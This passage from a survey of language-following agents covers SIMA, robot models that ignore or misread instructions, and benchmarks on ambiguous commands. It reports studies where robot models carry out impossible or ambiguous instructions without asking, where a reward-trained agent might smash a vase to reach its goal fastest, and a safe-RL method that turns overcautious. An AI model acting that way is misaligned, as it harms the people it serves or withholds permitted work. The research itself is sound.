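| No pre-training, typing errors | 86 / 64 / 69 | 97 / 13 / 56 |
| BERT, word representations averaged | 93 / 77 / 76 | 99 / 57 / 49 |
| BERT, extra trained layer, typing errors | 89 / 74 / 73 | 98 / 70 / 70 |
| People following the typed instructions | – / – / 75 | – / – / 69 |

Agents that scored almost perfectly on template instructions could still fail when the instructions used synonyms. In the putting task, the agent without pre-training got 98 per cent with "mug" and "tray" but did worse than chance when synonyms replaced both nouns. BERT helped because it represents words used in similar ways similarly, so the policy received much the same input for an instruction with "cushion" as for one with "pillow".

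Pre-training mattered less for instructions in people's own words than the results with synonyms suggest, because people often used the same noun as the template, which any of the agents could follow. In the putting task, the simpler BERT agent scored 49 per cent, while an agent with no pre-training that had practised with typing errors scored 56 per cent. The best result came from combining pre-training with practice on typing errors.

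The best agents did about as well as people who were new to the game, although that comparison used only five people and 20 episodes. Some instructions were impossible to follow reliably, such as one that asked for "a toy" on the bed when any of the objects could have been a toy. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agents must have been close to perfect on the instructions that made sense.

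The experiment tested only new wordings for familiar objects. BERT had learned from text alone, so it could relate an unfamiliar word to a familiar one, but it had no information about what the object looked like. An agent that had never seen a stool, or anything with a similar name, would still have had trouble finding one.

### Agents built on large models

Models trained on both images and text could supply that missing link. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presented SIMA, an agent from Google DeepMind that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating people whose play was paired with free-form instructions or descriptions rather than templated ones. The researchers tested it on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. On average it did 67 per cent better than agents trained on one environment each, and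 replacing its pre-trained vision networks with one trained from scratch made it substantially worse.

SIMA's language network was still trained from scratch. *SIMA 2* (2025), the report on its successor, explains that this limited the first agent to the words in its training annotations. SIMA 2 is instead a version of Google's Gemini model trained further on gameplay, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

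SIMA 2 has closed much of the gap for new scenes. When it started from saved positions that were absent from its training data, in games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced human players. It was nearly as good as people at interacting with and managing objects, but further behind in combat and gathering resources.

The agent handled new combinations and wordings that were well beyond the earlier agents. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English, and it chopped down a tree when the instruction was an axe emoji and a tree emoji. Asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it understood that this meant the red one. It also followed directions up a flight of stairs, into a room with a tentacle and along a hall to a headset. These individual demonstrations show that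 the agent can do such things, but not how often it succeeds. The next section covers rewording tests on robot models, which are more systematic.

Testing an agent on a new word is now harder, because Gemini had been trained on almost every ordinary English word before the agent's training began. Lake and Baroni could withhold "jump" because they controlled every sentence their networks were trained on, which is impractical with a model trained on internet text. The SIMA 2 researchers instead tested the agent in new worlds, including *Minecraft*, where Gemini's existing knowledge could help, and *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that had only been available since June 2024. They also used photorealistic scenes newly generated by another model, Genie 3.

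## Did agents use the words or guess the task from the scene?

An agent can succeed in a new scene without using its instruction if the scene reveals the task. For example, Branavan and colleagues' puzzle agent still scored about three quarters as high when trained without the tutorials. From 2018, researchers looked for this problem more systematically by training agents without text or by changing the text given to trained agents.

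### How a scene can determine the task

Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in four kitchens, each with one task. The first kitchen contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove, and its instruction is always "put the bowl in the drawer". A perfect language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, l), completes every task. A policy p(a | s) that never receives the text but has learned what people do in each kitchen also completes every task, and the demonstrations fit both policies equally well.

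Now add "put the bowl on the stove" to the first kitchen and make the two instructions equally common. As in the room with two ladders, p(a | s) can now be right in that kitchen at most half of the time. If the robot spends equal time in each kitchen, the best possible success rates are:

| Tasks in the training data | Policy with text | Policy without text |
|---|---|---|
| One in each kitchen | 100% | 100% |
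| Two in the first kitchen, one in each of the others | 100% | 87.5% |
| Two in every kitchen | 100% | 50% |
| Ten in every kitchen | 100% | 10% |

An average can hide the problem, as in the second row, where 87.5 per cent looks like a good score. The two tasks also have to be similarly common, because if nine in ten demonstrations in a kitchen use the drawer, a policy that always chooses the drawer is right 90 per cent of the time.

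Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the argument as an inequality:

I(l; a | s) ≤ H(l | s)

The left side measures how closely the action and the instruction are linked beyond what the scene explains. The right side, H, is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With one task per kitchen, H is 0, so the demonstrations contain no such link for a policy to learn. With two equally common tasks, H is 1 bit, and if one task is nine times as common as the other, H is 0.47 bits.

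This doesn't explain why a policy would ignore the text when it could use it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) both point to the quantity of visual data. One demonstration can contain hundreds of images but usually has a single sentence. In the model's input, the images take up hundreds of tokens, or units of input, and the sentence only a few dozen.

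### Navigation without text or vision

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained agents from three earlier projects with the text, the images or both replaced by zeros. One was the original Room-to-Room agent. Another had to approach whichever object a question mentioned in a simulated kitchen: a fridge, a microwave or a bin. Every agent still received its previous action and information about which moves were possible. The table gives success rates in per cent.

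| Input | Room-to-Room: training / new buildings | Kitchens: training / new |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 27.1 / 19.6 | 77.7 / 18.1 |
| Images only | 21.2 / 16.6 | 35.6 / 7.5 |
| Text only | 23.0 / 22.1 | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| Neither | 18.5 / 17.1 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
| Simple untrained rule | 15.9 / 16.3 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

In familiar kitchens, the agent without text reached the right object 35.6 per cent of the time, close to the one in three it would get if it always found an object but had to guess which one was wanted. In Room-to-Room, the text was more useful than the images. The agent without images did better in new buildings than the complete agent, while the agent without text did about as well as the rule of walking in a random direction.

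The text-only agent had this advantage only with teacher forcing. With student forcing, where agents follow their own choices during training, the complete agent succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time in new buildings, compared with 13.9 per cent for text only and 13.3 per cent for images only.

Thomason and colleagues also tested programs that answer questions about simulated rooms. In one dataset, a program answered 48.8 per cent of questions correctly without images and 64.0 per cent with them. Half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were "grey". The creators of the other dataset had arranged objects at random so that a program would need both the question and the scene. The program scored 88.3 per cent with both inputs and at most 43.5 per cent with either one alone, barely above the 41.7 per cent from guessing. So researchers can largely prevent these short cuts through the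 way they build a dataset.

In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) found that two stronger Room-to-Room agents also gained little from vision in new buildings. There, the follower from the speaker-follower system succeeded 29.0 per cent of the time when trained with images and 35.2 per cent when trained without them. The other agent's success rates were 40.5 and 39.7 per cent. Images helped both agents in the training buildings, which suggests that they had learned what particular rooms looked like.

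These agents used the words, but mostly by matching them to the shape of the route. If an instruction is to turn left at the couch and the graph allows only one left turn, the agent can follow it without recognising the couch. Hu and colleagues improved the second agent by combining three predictors, one using image features, one using the names of detected objects and one using no vision. This raised success in new buildings to 51.9 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for a single predictor given the same information.

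To find out which words mattered, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, masked either all the nouns or the direction words ("left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop") in the instructions given to nine trained agents. Because masking any words could lower success, they also masked the same number of words at random for comparison. The table shows the relative change in success, so a drop from 50 to 40 per cent counts as −20 per cent.

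| Dataset | Nouns masked | As many random words | Direction words masked | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room (four agents) | −20 to −38% | −8 to −31% | −11 to −23% | −3 to −12% |
| Room-Across-Room, English (two agents) | −32 to −48% | −23 to −35% | −28 to −39% | −9 to −14% |
| Touchdown, city streets (three agents) | −6 to −36% | −15 to −55% | −45 to −90% | −8 to −23% |

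The indoor agents responded to both kinds of word, though one still succeeded about 46 per cent of the time with all the nouns removed, down from 57 per cent. Removing the nouns hurt every outdoor agent less than removing random words did, so these agents made little use of the shops and signs that the directions mentioned.

Even the indoor agents may not have linked the nouns to the right objects. When Zhu and colleagues left the text alone and blanked out the mentioned objects in the images, success fell by 5 to 24 per cent. Blanking out the same number of randomly chosen objects lowered it by almost as much, 3 to 20 per cent.

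### Robots that do the usual task

Most tests of this kind on vision-language-action models use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites of ten. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, but in the other three suites the scene usually identifies the task.

Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO with and without instructions. Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and removed the text only at test time. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate with the instruction and the second is the rate without it.

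| Suite | Trained without text | OpenVLA-OFT, text removed at test | π0.5, text removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 / 90.2 | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.8 / 68.2 |
| Object | 98.8 / 99.6 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 |
| Long | 92.0 / 86.0 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 92.4 / 71.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 / 9.8 | 97.9 / 10.0 | 98.0 / 10.2 |

The Goal results are almost exactly what the kitchen example predicts for ten tasks in one scene. The problem also appears in another benchmark, RoboCasa. On 24 tabletop tasks there, the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for the one trained with them. Models differ in how much they depend on the text, however. Without it, the average success rate of a third model, π0, fell from 94.2 to 18.5 per cent on LIBERO.

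Doing well without text shows only that the text was unnecessary. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models would respond to a different request. For example, it replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the original object.

Fang and colleagues built a larger test of this kind, with 50 new tasks in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.4 per cent of the new tasks and did the scene's original task in 78.6 per cent of attempts. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent. When the researchers removed the original task's object from one group of scenes, average success across three models rose from 20 to 40 per cent. At least some of the failures therefore happened because the familiar object was present, not because the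 models couldn't do the new task.

Lin and colleagues tested a model with images that contradicted its instructions. The model had learned short movements from instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching image, it moved in the correct direction in 98 of 100 cases. With no image, it did so in 63. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so in 35, which is worse than chance.

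All these instructions concern what to do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested instructions about how to do it, such as grasping a carrot by its green end. They collected failed attempts by five models and gave the recordings to a large model, which wrote a correction for each attempt. The robot then tried again from the same starting position with the correction, a version giving the opposite advice, or the original instruction and a new random seed.

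| Models | New seed only | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The first column makes the corrections look worse than they are, because the corrected robots kept the seed that had already led to a failure. The comparison with reversed advice is fairer, and the difference there was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Some corrections may have been wrong, although 44 of the 50 the researchers checked fitted the failure.

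### Fragile wording and memorised movements

In several studies from 2026, rewording instructions did robots' performance a great deal of harm, which would not happen if they simply ignored the instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite fell from 85.6 to 47.6 per cent with paraphrased instructions. Replacing individual words lowered success by 14.8 percentage points, typing errors and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but the losses were similar on the rest.

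In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested models on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the Goal instructions. SmolVLA's score fell from 72.0 to 4.5 per cent, VLA-Adapter's from 98.2 to 46.8, and π0.5's from 93.0 to 73.6. The models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) scored between 51.2 and 82.2 per cent on the same test set. The model most robust to changes in the scene ranked only fourth on reworded instructions, so robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

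Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what π0.5 does when it fails. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 attempts. In 69 per cent, the robot repeated a movement from its training, either for the original task, for another task, or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27 per cent. In the Goal scene, a changed instruction often triggered the memorised movement for some other task, so the words did affect the robot's behaviour.

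The robot could also see where objects were, and adjusted its reach when the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres. But when they swapped the target with another object, the robot often went to the target's old place. In nine attempts they made both changes, and every time the robot tracked the object now in the old place instead of the one the instruction named.

In the kitchen example, a policy can also rely on the text and ignore the scene. If "put the bowl in the drawer" always goes with the same movement, the policy can treat the sentence as a label for that movement and never learn to look for the bowl.

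### How one model can be both insensitive and fragile

A policy may have learned to do one of three things with a sentence, and each leads to a different pattern of results.

| What the policy has learned | Reworded instruction | Instruction for another task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| To ignore the text | Does the task | Does the original task |
| To use the sentence as a label | May fail | Repeats a memorised movement, right or wrong |
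| To connect the words to the scene | Does the task | Does the new task |

Rewording the instructions can't distinguish the first row from the third. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions for OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, which was consistent with either row. They then tested it with no instruction and with instructions that named a different object, and only then concluded that the model made little use of the text.

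One model can also behave differently from scene to scene. Li and colleagues measured this by giving each model the instruction for another task while still scoring it on the original one:

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, this share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97 per cent. The newer OpenVLA-OFT had a share of 2 per cent on the Object suite and 100 per cent on the Goal suite. On the Object suite, it picked up the original target object 96 per cent of the time even when the instruction named another one.

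Rewording an instruction can't normally lower a score by more than the part that depends on the instruction. Almost none of OpenVLA-OFT's score on Object depended on the instruction, while rewording lowered its score on Goal by 10.4 points. OpenVLA depended on the instruction for at least 97 per cent of its success on each of the four suites, and rewording lowered its scores by 15.6 to 38.0 points. Heavy dependence on the instruction makes a loss possible but doesn't determine its size. π0.5 depended on the instruction for 67 per cent of its success on Object, but rewording didn't lower its score there.

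The choice of paraphrases also matters. On LIBERO-Para, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points instead of 10.4. Li and colleagues note that their paraphrases kept the references to objects intact, while LIBERO-Para traces most of its drop to changes in those references.

A model that fails on a reworded instruction may still have identified the correct task. Yin and Zhang compared the movement each model predicted for a paraphrase with those it predicted for the ten original Goal instructions. The closest match was the correct task 94 per cent of the time for π0.5, 68 per cent for VLA-Adapter and 52 per cent for SmolVLA, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In VLA-Adapter, they then replaced the paraphrase's internal features with those of the original sentence, just before the last block of the part that produces the movement. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. Rewording had shifted the features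 enough to disrupt the movement, even though they still identified the task.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found similarly mixed results in π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. Using synonyms or naming objects that weren't in the scene changed the predicted movements relatively little, while empty instructions and reversed directions, such as "right" for "left", changed them strongly. If a model connected nouns to objects, naming an absent object should also change its predictions strongly. However, the study measured changes in predicted movements on recorded data, not whether the robot completed its task.

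### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks in each scene, which Lian and colleagues recommend as the long-term solution. Because this is expensive, most researchers have tried to get more out of existing demonstrations. The tests in the table differ, so the gains aren't comparable.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on paraphrases (Li and colleagues) | OpenVLA, reworded instructions | 47.6% | 83.6% |
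| Encode the text separately (Yin and Zhang) | VLA-Adapter, reworded instructions | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| Exaggerate the effect of the text (Fang and colleagues) | π0.5, new tasks in familiar scenes | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Reward actions that reveal the instruction (Lian and colleagues) | Four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Same instruction, different movements (Chen and colleagues) | π0.5, objects swapped | 36% | 59% |
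| Pre-train partly without images (Lin and colleagues) | Real-robot tasks | 38.3% | 83.3% |
| Describe each movement (Park and colleagues) | Moves in the direction a correction gives | 53% | 84% |

Paraphrases gave the clearest result. Li and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA further on its own demonstrations, using 210 phrasings of the ten instructions. A second copy received the same extra training with the original sentences and scored only 50.8 per cent on paraphrases. The first copy scored 83.6 per cent on phrasings withheld from training. It still failed almost every time it received the wrong instruction, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring the text. But a language model wrote all the paraphrases, and people's own wording could be harder.

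Yin and Zhang used no paraphrases. They passed the instruction through a separate language model that doesn't receive the image, and they retrained the part of the agent that produces movements. The gain was large for the two smaller models but only two points for π0.5, which had trained on much more varied data.

The method that Fang and colleagues propose works without retraining the original model. It compares the movement the model predicts with the instruction, a_l, to the one predicted from the image alone, a₀, and exaggerates the difference:

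a = a₀ + ω(a_l − a₀)

Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left, towards the familiar object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4, a shift of 6 centimetres to the right. Setting ω = 2 doubles the shift to 12, so the gripper moves 2 centimetres to the right. The best results came from training a second, vision-only model to supply a₀. Even then, π0.5 did the scene's original task in 36.2 per cent of attempts, more often than it did the requested one.

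Lian and colleagues apply a similar comparison during training, adding an objective that favours actions from which one could work out the instruction. With this objective, a real robot picked up the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 without it.

Chen and colleagues addressed the opposite shortcut, in which the instruction alone determines the movement. They mirrored or shifted recorded scenes so that the same instruction required a different movement, then trained on both versions. They also tested the idea on a real robot, using 400 demonstrations either from one layout or spread over four. With objects in new positions, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training on one layout and 35 of 40 after training on four.

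Lin and colleagues cut demonstrations into short movements, described each in words, and removed the images from this part of the training data. The 45-point gain in the table is over a model with no robot pre-training, so some of it probably came from pre-training in general. The gain is also in task success, which can rise without the robot following its instructions more closely.

Park and colleagues added descriptions of each stage of a movement to 43,771 demonstrations. Models trained on these descriptions moved in the direction a correction specified 84 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for models trained on the original instructions, where chance is 50. The researchers then tested them on tasks where only the instruction contained the necessary information. In one, an invisible barrier stood on one side of a carrot, and the robot was instructed to approach from the other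 side. Every time the robot completed the task, its gripper had passed over the barrier. Most of the added descriptions specified a direction of movement, and very few mentioned which side to approach an object from.

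## What happened when an instruction left something unsaid?

An agent can follow every word of its instruction and still do something the speaker didn't want, because people leave a lot out. Suppose someone tells a household robot to "put a mug on the table". The kitchen has four mugs, two of them dirty. The robot can place a mug upright, upside down or on its side, near the speaker or at the far end, and it can avoid a vase or knock it over. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 outcomes, all with a mug on the table. The speaker wants to drink coffee, so only two are acceptable: either clean mug, upright, within reach, with the vase intact. If one of the clean mugs has a crack the speaker hasn't noticed, they would want only one of those two outcomes once they knew about it.

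*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow. A system that follows instructions literally might produce any of the 48 outcomes, as King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. One that follows intentions would produce one of the two, and one that follows informed preferences would pick the sound mug. Preferences inferred from behaviour are less reliable, since someone who has used the cracked mug every morning appears to prefer it. Gabriel suggests that inferring intentions from instructions may require understanding the culture and practices that give words their implied meaning. Even a correctly inferred intention may be misinformed or harmful.

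The simplest instruction reward, r(s, l), is 1 for all 48 outcomes. Because later rewards count for less, an agent trained on it would choose whichever outcome it could reach fastest, even if that meant going through the vase.

### Four kinds of omission

| What the instruction leaves out | Example | How designers usually settled it before 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the way | "Take the blue path to the chair", when the agent faces away from the path | Rules for inferring them, as in MARCO, or trial and error |
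| Which of several readings the speaker means | "Put a red circle north of a blue square" | A convention, as in AGILE, or whatever the training examples showed |
| Limits on side effects | "Clean the house", with a television in the way | Mostly not at all |
| Whether the task is possible | "Go to the green torch", in a room without one | Mostly not at all, because training included no such commands |

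Some designers accepted every reading of an incomplete instruction. AGILE's designers, for example, accepted an L-shape in any position. This works well if the speaker doesn't mind which reading the agent follows. Demonstrations can convey some unstated limits, since people carrying a mug rarely break a vase on the way. But a policy learned from them may not stay within those limits in scenes unlike the demonstrations.

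The data for MARCO's buildings doesn't always determine which way the follower faces at the start, so researchers had to choose a convention, and this seemingly trivial choice can affect the results. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) tried two in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*. Their basic network followed 13.5 per cent of complete directions when it started facing a fixed compass direction, and 24.8 per cent when it started a quarter turn away from the correct heading.

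Many researchers avoided the problem through their choice of data. In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) call a navigation instruction ambiguous if it could refer to more than one goal location, and underspecified if it doesn't describe the route. They classify the directions in MARCO's buildings and in Room-to-Room as neither ambiguous nor underspecified. That classification describes what the designers wanted better than what people wrote, since MARCO failed on most of its directions when it couldn't infer missing actions.

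### Asking why the speaker chose these words

An agent can choose between readings of an instruction by considering how the speaker would have expressed each one, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning. In an example from Fried and colleagues, the instruction is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An agent that passes both objects and continues to a sofa has followed the instruction literally. But a speaker who wanted the agent to reach the sofa would probably have mentioned it, so the speaker more likely meant the shorter route.

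Their system, like the later speaker-follower system, uses a speaker network to help choose among the routes that a listener network proposes. They also tested it on three tasks in which each text had five instructions. The table shows how often the system reached the intended final state.

| Task | Listener alone | With the speaker network |
|---|---|---|
| MARCO's buildings, single sentences | 68.4% | 71.6% |
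| MARCO's buildings, complete directions | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Mixing coloured liquids | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Moving figures around a scene | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Rearranging shapes | 69.6% | 69.6% |

The system used ten networks of each kind. Twenty listener networks scored only 68.5 per cent on single sentences, so the gain didn't come simply from using more networks.

This method can help only if people would describe the two outcomes differently. Someone asking for a mug would use the same words whether or not the robot was about to break a vase, so the speaker network has no basis for scoring the outcome in which the vase survives higher.

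### Stating the limits

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let people state such limits directly. Their example is a cleaning robot that mustn't knock over the television, even if the television stands on the best path. The task still comes from a reward function, and a sentence x adds a prohibition. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

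J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ h(x)

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of doing what the sentence forbids, and h(x) is how much of that the sentence allows. Keeping costs separate from rewards avoids a familiar problem with large penalties, which can teach an agent to stop moving altogether.

The researchers collected 984 prohibitions from online workers for a grid world with lava, water and grass. Some set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them", and others depended on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". A network called the constraint interpreter turns each prohibition into a map of forbidden squares and an estimate of h, the number of violations allowed. For the lava budget, it should mark every visible lava square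 and output 5. The policy also receives the number of violations so far minus h, which in this example is −2 after three steps on lava and 1 after six.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on new sentences and changed the value of a key, one of the objects it could collect, from 3 to −3. The agent had to learn the new task without any penalties from the environment. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but the researchers considered the benchmark far from solved.

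The interpreter was trained with a program that computed the true cost of every step, so the designer still had to define each hazard in code. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) presents a later method that uses language models to predict the costs instead. This method sometimes classifies safe actions as violations, which makes the agent overcautious. Both methods still require someone to anticipate problems like the one with the television and mention them.

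### Letting the agent ask

An agent that could ask questions wouldn't have to guess what an instruction left out. In *Talk the Walk*, de Vries, Shuster and colleagues (2018) collected more than 10,000 conversations between pairs of people navigating photographed streets in New York. The "tourist" could see the street but didn't know the destination. The "guide" had a map with the destination marked but didn't know where the tourist was. Pairs had three attempts to declare that the tourist had arrived, and they succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time.

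The artificial pairs had a much simpler conversation. The tourist wandered at random and reported what it saw, and the guide tried to work out whether the tourist had arrived, without asking questions or giving directions. The tourist received a list of nearby landmarks instead of photographs, because the models could barely recognise landmarks in images. The best pair using English succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 18.75 per cent for three random guesses among the 16 locations. When the two networks could exchange lists of numbers instead of words, they succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time.

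Thomason and colleagues added dialogue to navigation in the Room-to-Room buildings. They gave pairs of people a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", in a house where two to four rooms had one. One person, the navigator, could move, ask a question or guess that they had arrived. The other could see the next five steps of the shortest path and answered in their own words. The 2,050 conversations average about three questions each. In about 5 per cent, the navigator happened to find the right room without asking.

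The researchers then trained an agent to continue from the recorded questions and answers. In new buildings, it got 2.35 metres closer to the goal with the whole conversation, 1.90 metres with only the name of the object, and 1.74 metres with no text. The people who had held the conversations got roughly 8.5 metres closer. The dialogue helped the agent a little, but the agent never decided when or what to ask. Thomason and colleagues describe two other systems in which the agent could ask for help, but a program generated the replies. *DialNav* (2025) later introduced a task in which the guide isn't all-knowing, with 2,231 new human conversations.

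### When to give an instruction and when to explain what is valuable

A speaker can also leave less unsaid by explaining what they value. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), from just after the period this history covers, compares instructions, which specify an action to take, with descriptions, which give information about the reward function.

In the mushroom-picking example, a listener visits patches with three kinds of mushroom each and picks one mushroom from every patch. There are nine kinds in all, combining three colours with three patterns. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and pattern values. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue -2, while spots are worth 1, no pattern 0 and stripes -1. The speaker knows these values, but the listener doesn't. The speaker can see only the first patch and may say only one thing.

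The number of patches, H, is called the horizon, and it represents how long the listener has to act on its own. The speaker chooses the utterance with the highest value of

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch and U_future is its average reward in an unknown one.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. The speaker could say "take the spotted red mushroom". A literal listener takes it now and whenever it appears again, but picks at random in other patches, which gives U_present = 1 and U_future = 0.25. Or the speaker could say "green is worth 2". This doesn't help in the first patch, where a random choice averages −0.67, but a listener that takes a green mushroom whenever it can averages 1.29 in later patches.

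| Number of patches (H) | Average reward after the instruction | Average reward after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.09 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 possible first patches and let the speaker choose the best available utterance. Instructions were better for a single patch, and descriptions were better when the listener had to act alone for longer.

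A listener can also learn more than the literal content by asking why a speaker would have chosen this utterance. If the speaker recommends the spotted red mushroom over the plain red one, spots are probably good. How far to take this depends on the horizon, which the listener may not know. The researchers' listener therefore estimates the horizon and the values together:

p(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H p(u | w, s, H) p(H) p(w)

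Here w is the set of values, s is the visible patch and u is the utterance. An instruction suggests that the speaker was planning over a short horizon, so the listener draws only cautious conclusions about other patches, whereas a description suggests a longer one.

To test this, the researchers had 99 people advise 28 tourists each, choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. Each tourist would visit one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. People mostly gave instructions when there was only the visible patch and descriptions when there were more. With this advice, a literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 in future patches, listeners that assumed a fixed horizon 0.83 or 0.91, and the listener that estimated the horizon 0.94. Most of the benefit came from inferring more from instructions than their literal meaning.

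This is good evidence that people adapt what they say to how independently the listener will act. But the setting left out much of what makes language difficult. The listener already knew what every word meant, and each choice took a single step. The menus also covered everything that affected the reward, whereas a person describing what they value in a kitchen could forget to mention the vase.

### People also misunderstand each other

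People sometimes failed to follow the instructions too, so it may seem unfair to expect agents to always succeed. When Fried and colleagues asked online workers to follow directions that other people had written, the workers succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time in MARCO's buildings, 83.3 per cent with the liquids, 78.0 per cent with the figures and 66.0 per cent with the shapes.

However, the people who wrote the instructions could have avoided some of these failures. The researchers built a system that writes possible directions and checks them with a listener network to choose which to give. People followed its directions for the shapes correctly 88.0 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more than they did with directions written by people. In one case, the human writer had said to put a shape back without saying where, and the system included the position. The system also did slightly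 better than human writers in MARCO's buildings, but worse on the other two tasks.

People can also notice that something is missing and ask, which most of these agents could not do. Asking doesn't always work, as the failed conversations in New York show, but it gives the speaker a chance to correct a misunderstanding before the listener acts.

### Ambiguous and impossible commands in 2025 and 2026

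Large pre-trained models can ask sensible questions in English, but they seldom do so unless prompted. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gave six models photographs of indoor scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. Some referred to objects that weren't there or to one of several similar objects. Others were impossible, contradictory or dependent on the user's taste, such as "Hand me my favorite drink". The researchers counted a response as correct if the model asked for clarification or otherwise held back from acting.

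The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back 39.0 per cent of the time, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for planning robot actions, did so 16.5 per cent of the time. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3 per cent when an object was missing and 2.6 per cent when several objects fitted the description. GPT 5.4 most often failed by picking one of the possible targets without asking. It held back less often when given more time to reason, perhaps because it found more ways to make a plan work.

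Telling the models in advance that they could decline raised their scores from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4 to 88.3 per cent for GPT 5.4 Mini. The models were therefore able to object but tended to assume that they should act. However, every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The test also treats picking one of several wooden blocks without asking as a mistake, even though the speaker might not care which one the robot moves.

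Vision-language-action models have more trouble declining an instruction, since they output movements instead of plans in words. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) changed the instructions for LIBERO's simulated tasks so that they contradicted themselves, named absent objects, assumed something false about the scene or asked for something physically impossible. Eight models still completed the original task in 22.5 to 77.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 78.7 to 99.0 per cent under valid instructions. With self-contradictory instructions, π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8 per cent of attempts, almost as often as with valid ones. Such results would be expected if the models often infer the task from the scene.

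A model that failed to complete the task hadn't necessarily declined it. Hou and colleagues examined failed attempts where the same model had succeeded with the valid instruction. On average, the gripper still made 59 to 74 per cent of its usual approach towards the original object. Adding a prompt to check whether the task made sense didn't reliably help. It lowered OpenVLA's completion rate by 5.4 percentage points on the faulty instructions but by 20.2 points on the valid ones.

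Some researchers have built systems that can question or refuse an instruction. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds a special output that lets a robot model reject a defective instruction. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) uses one part to control the robot's movements and another to ask questions when, for example, someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several on the table.

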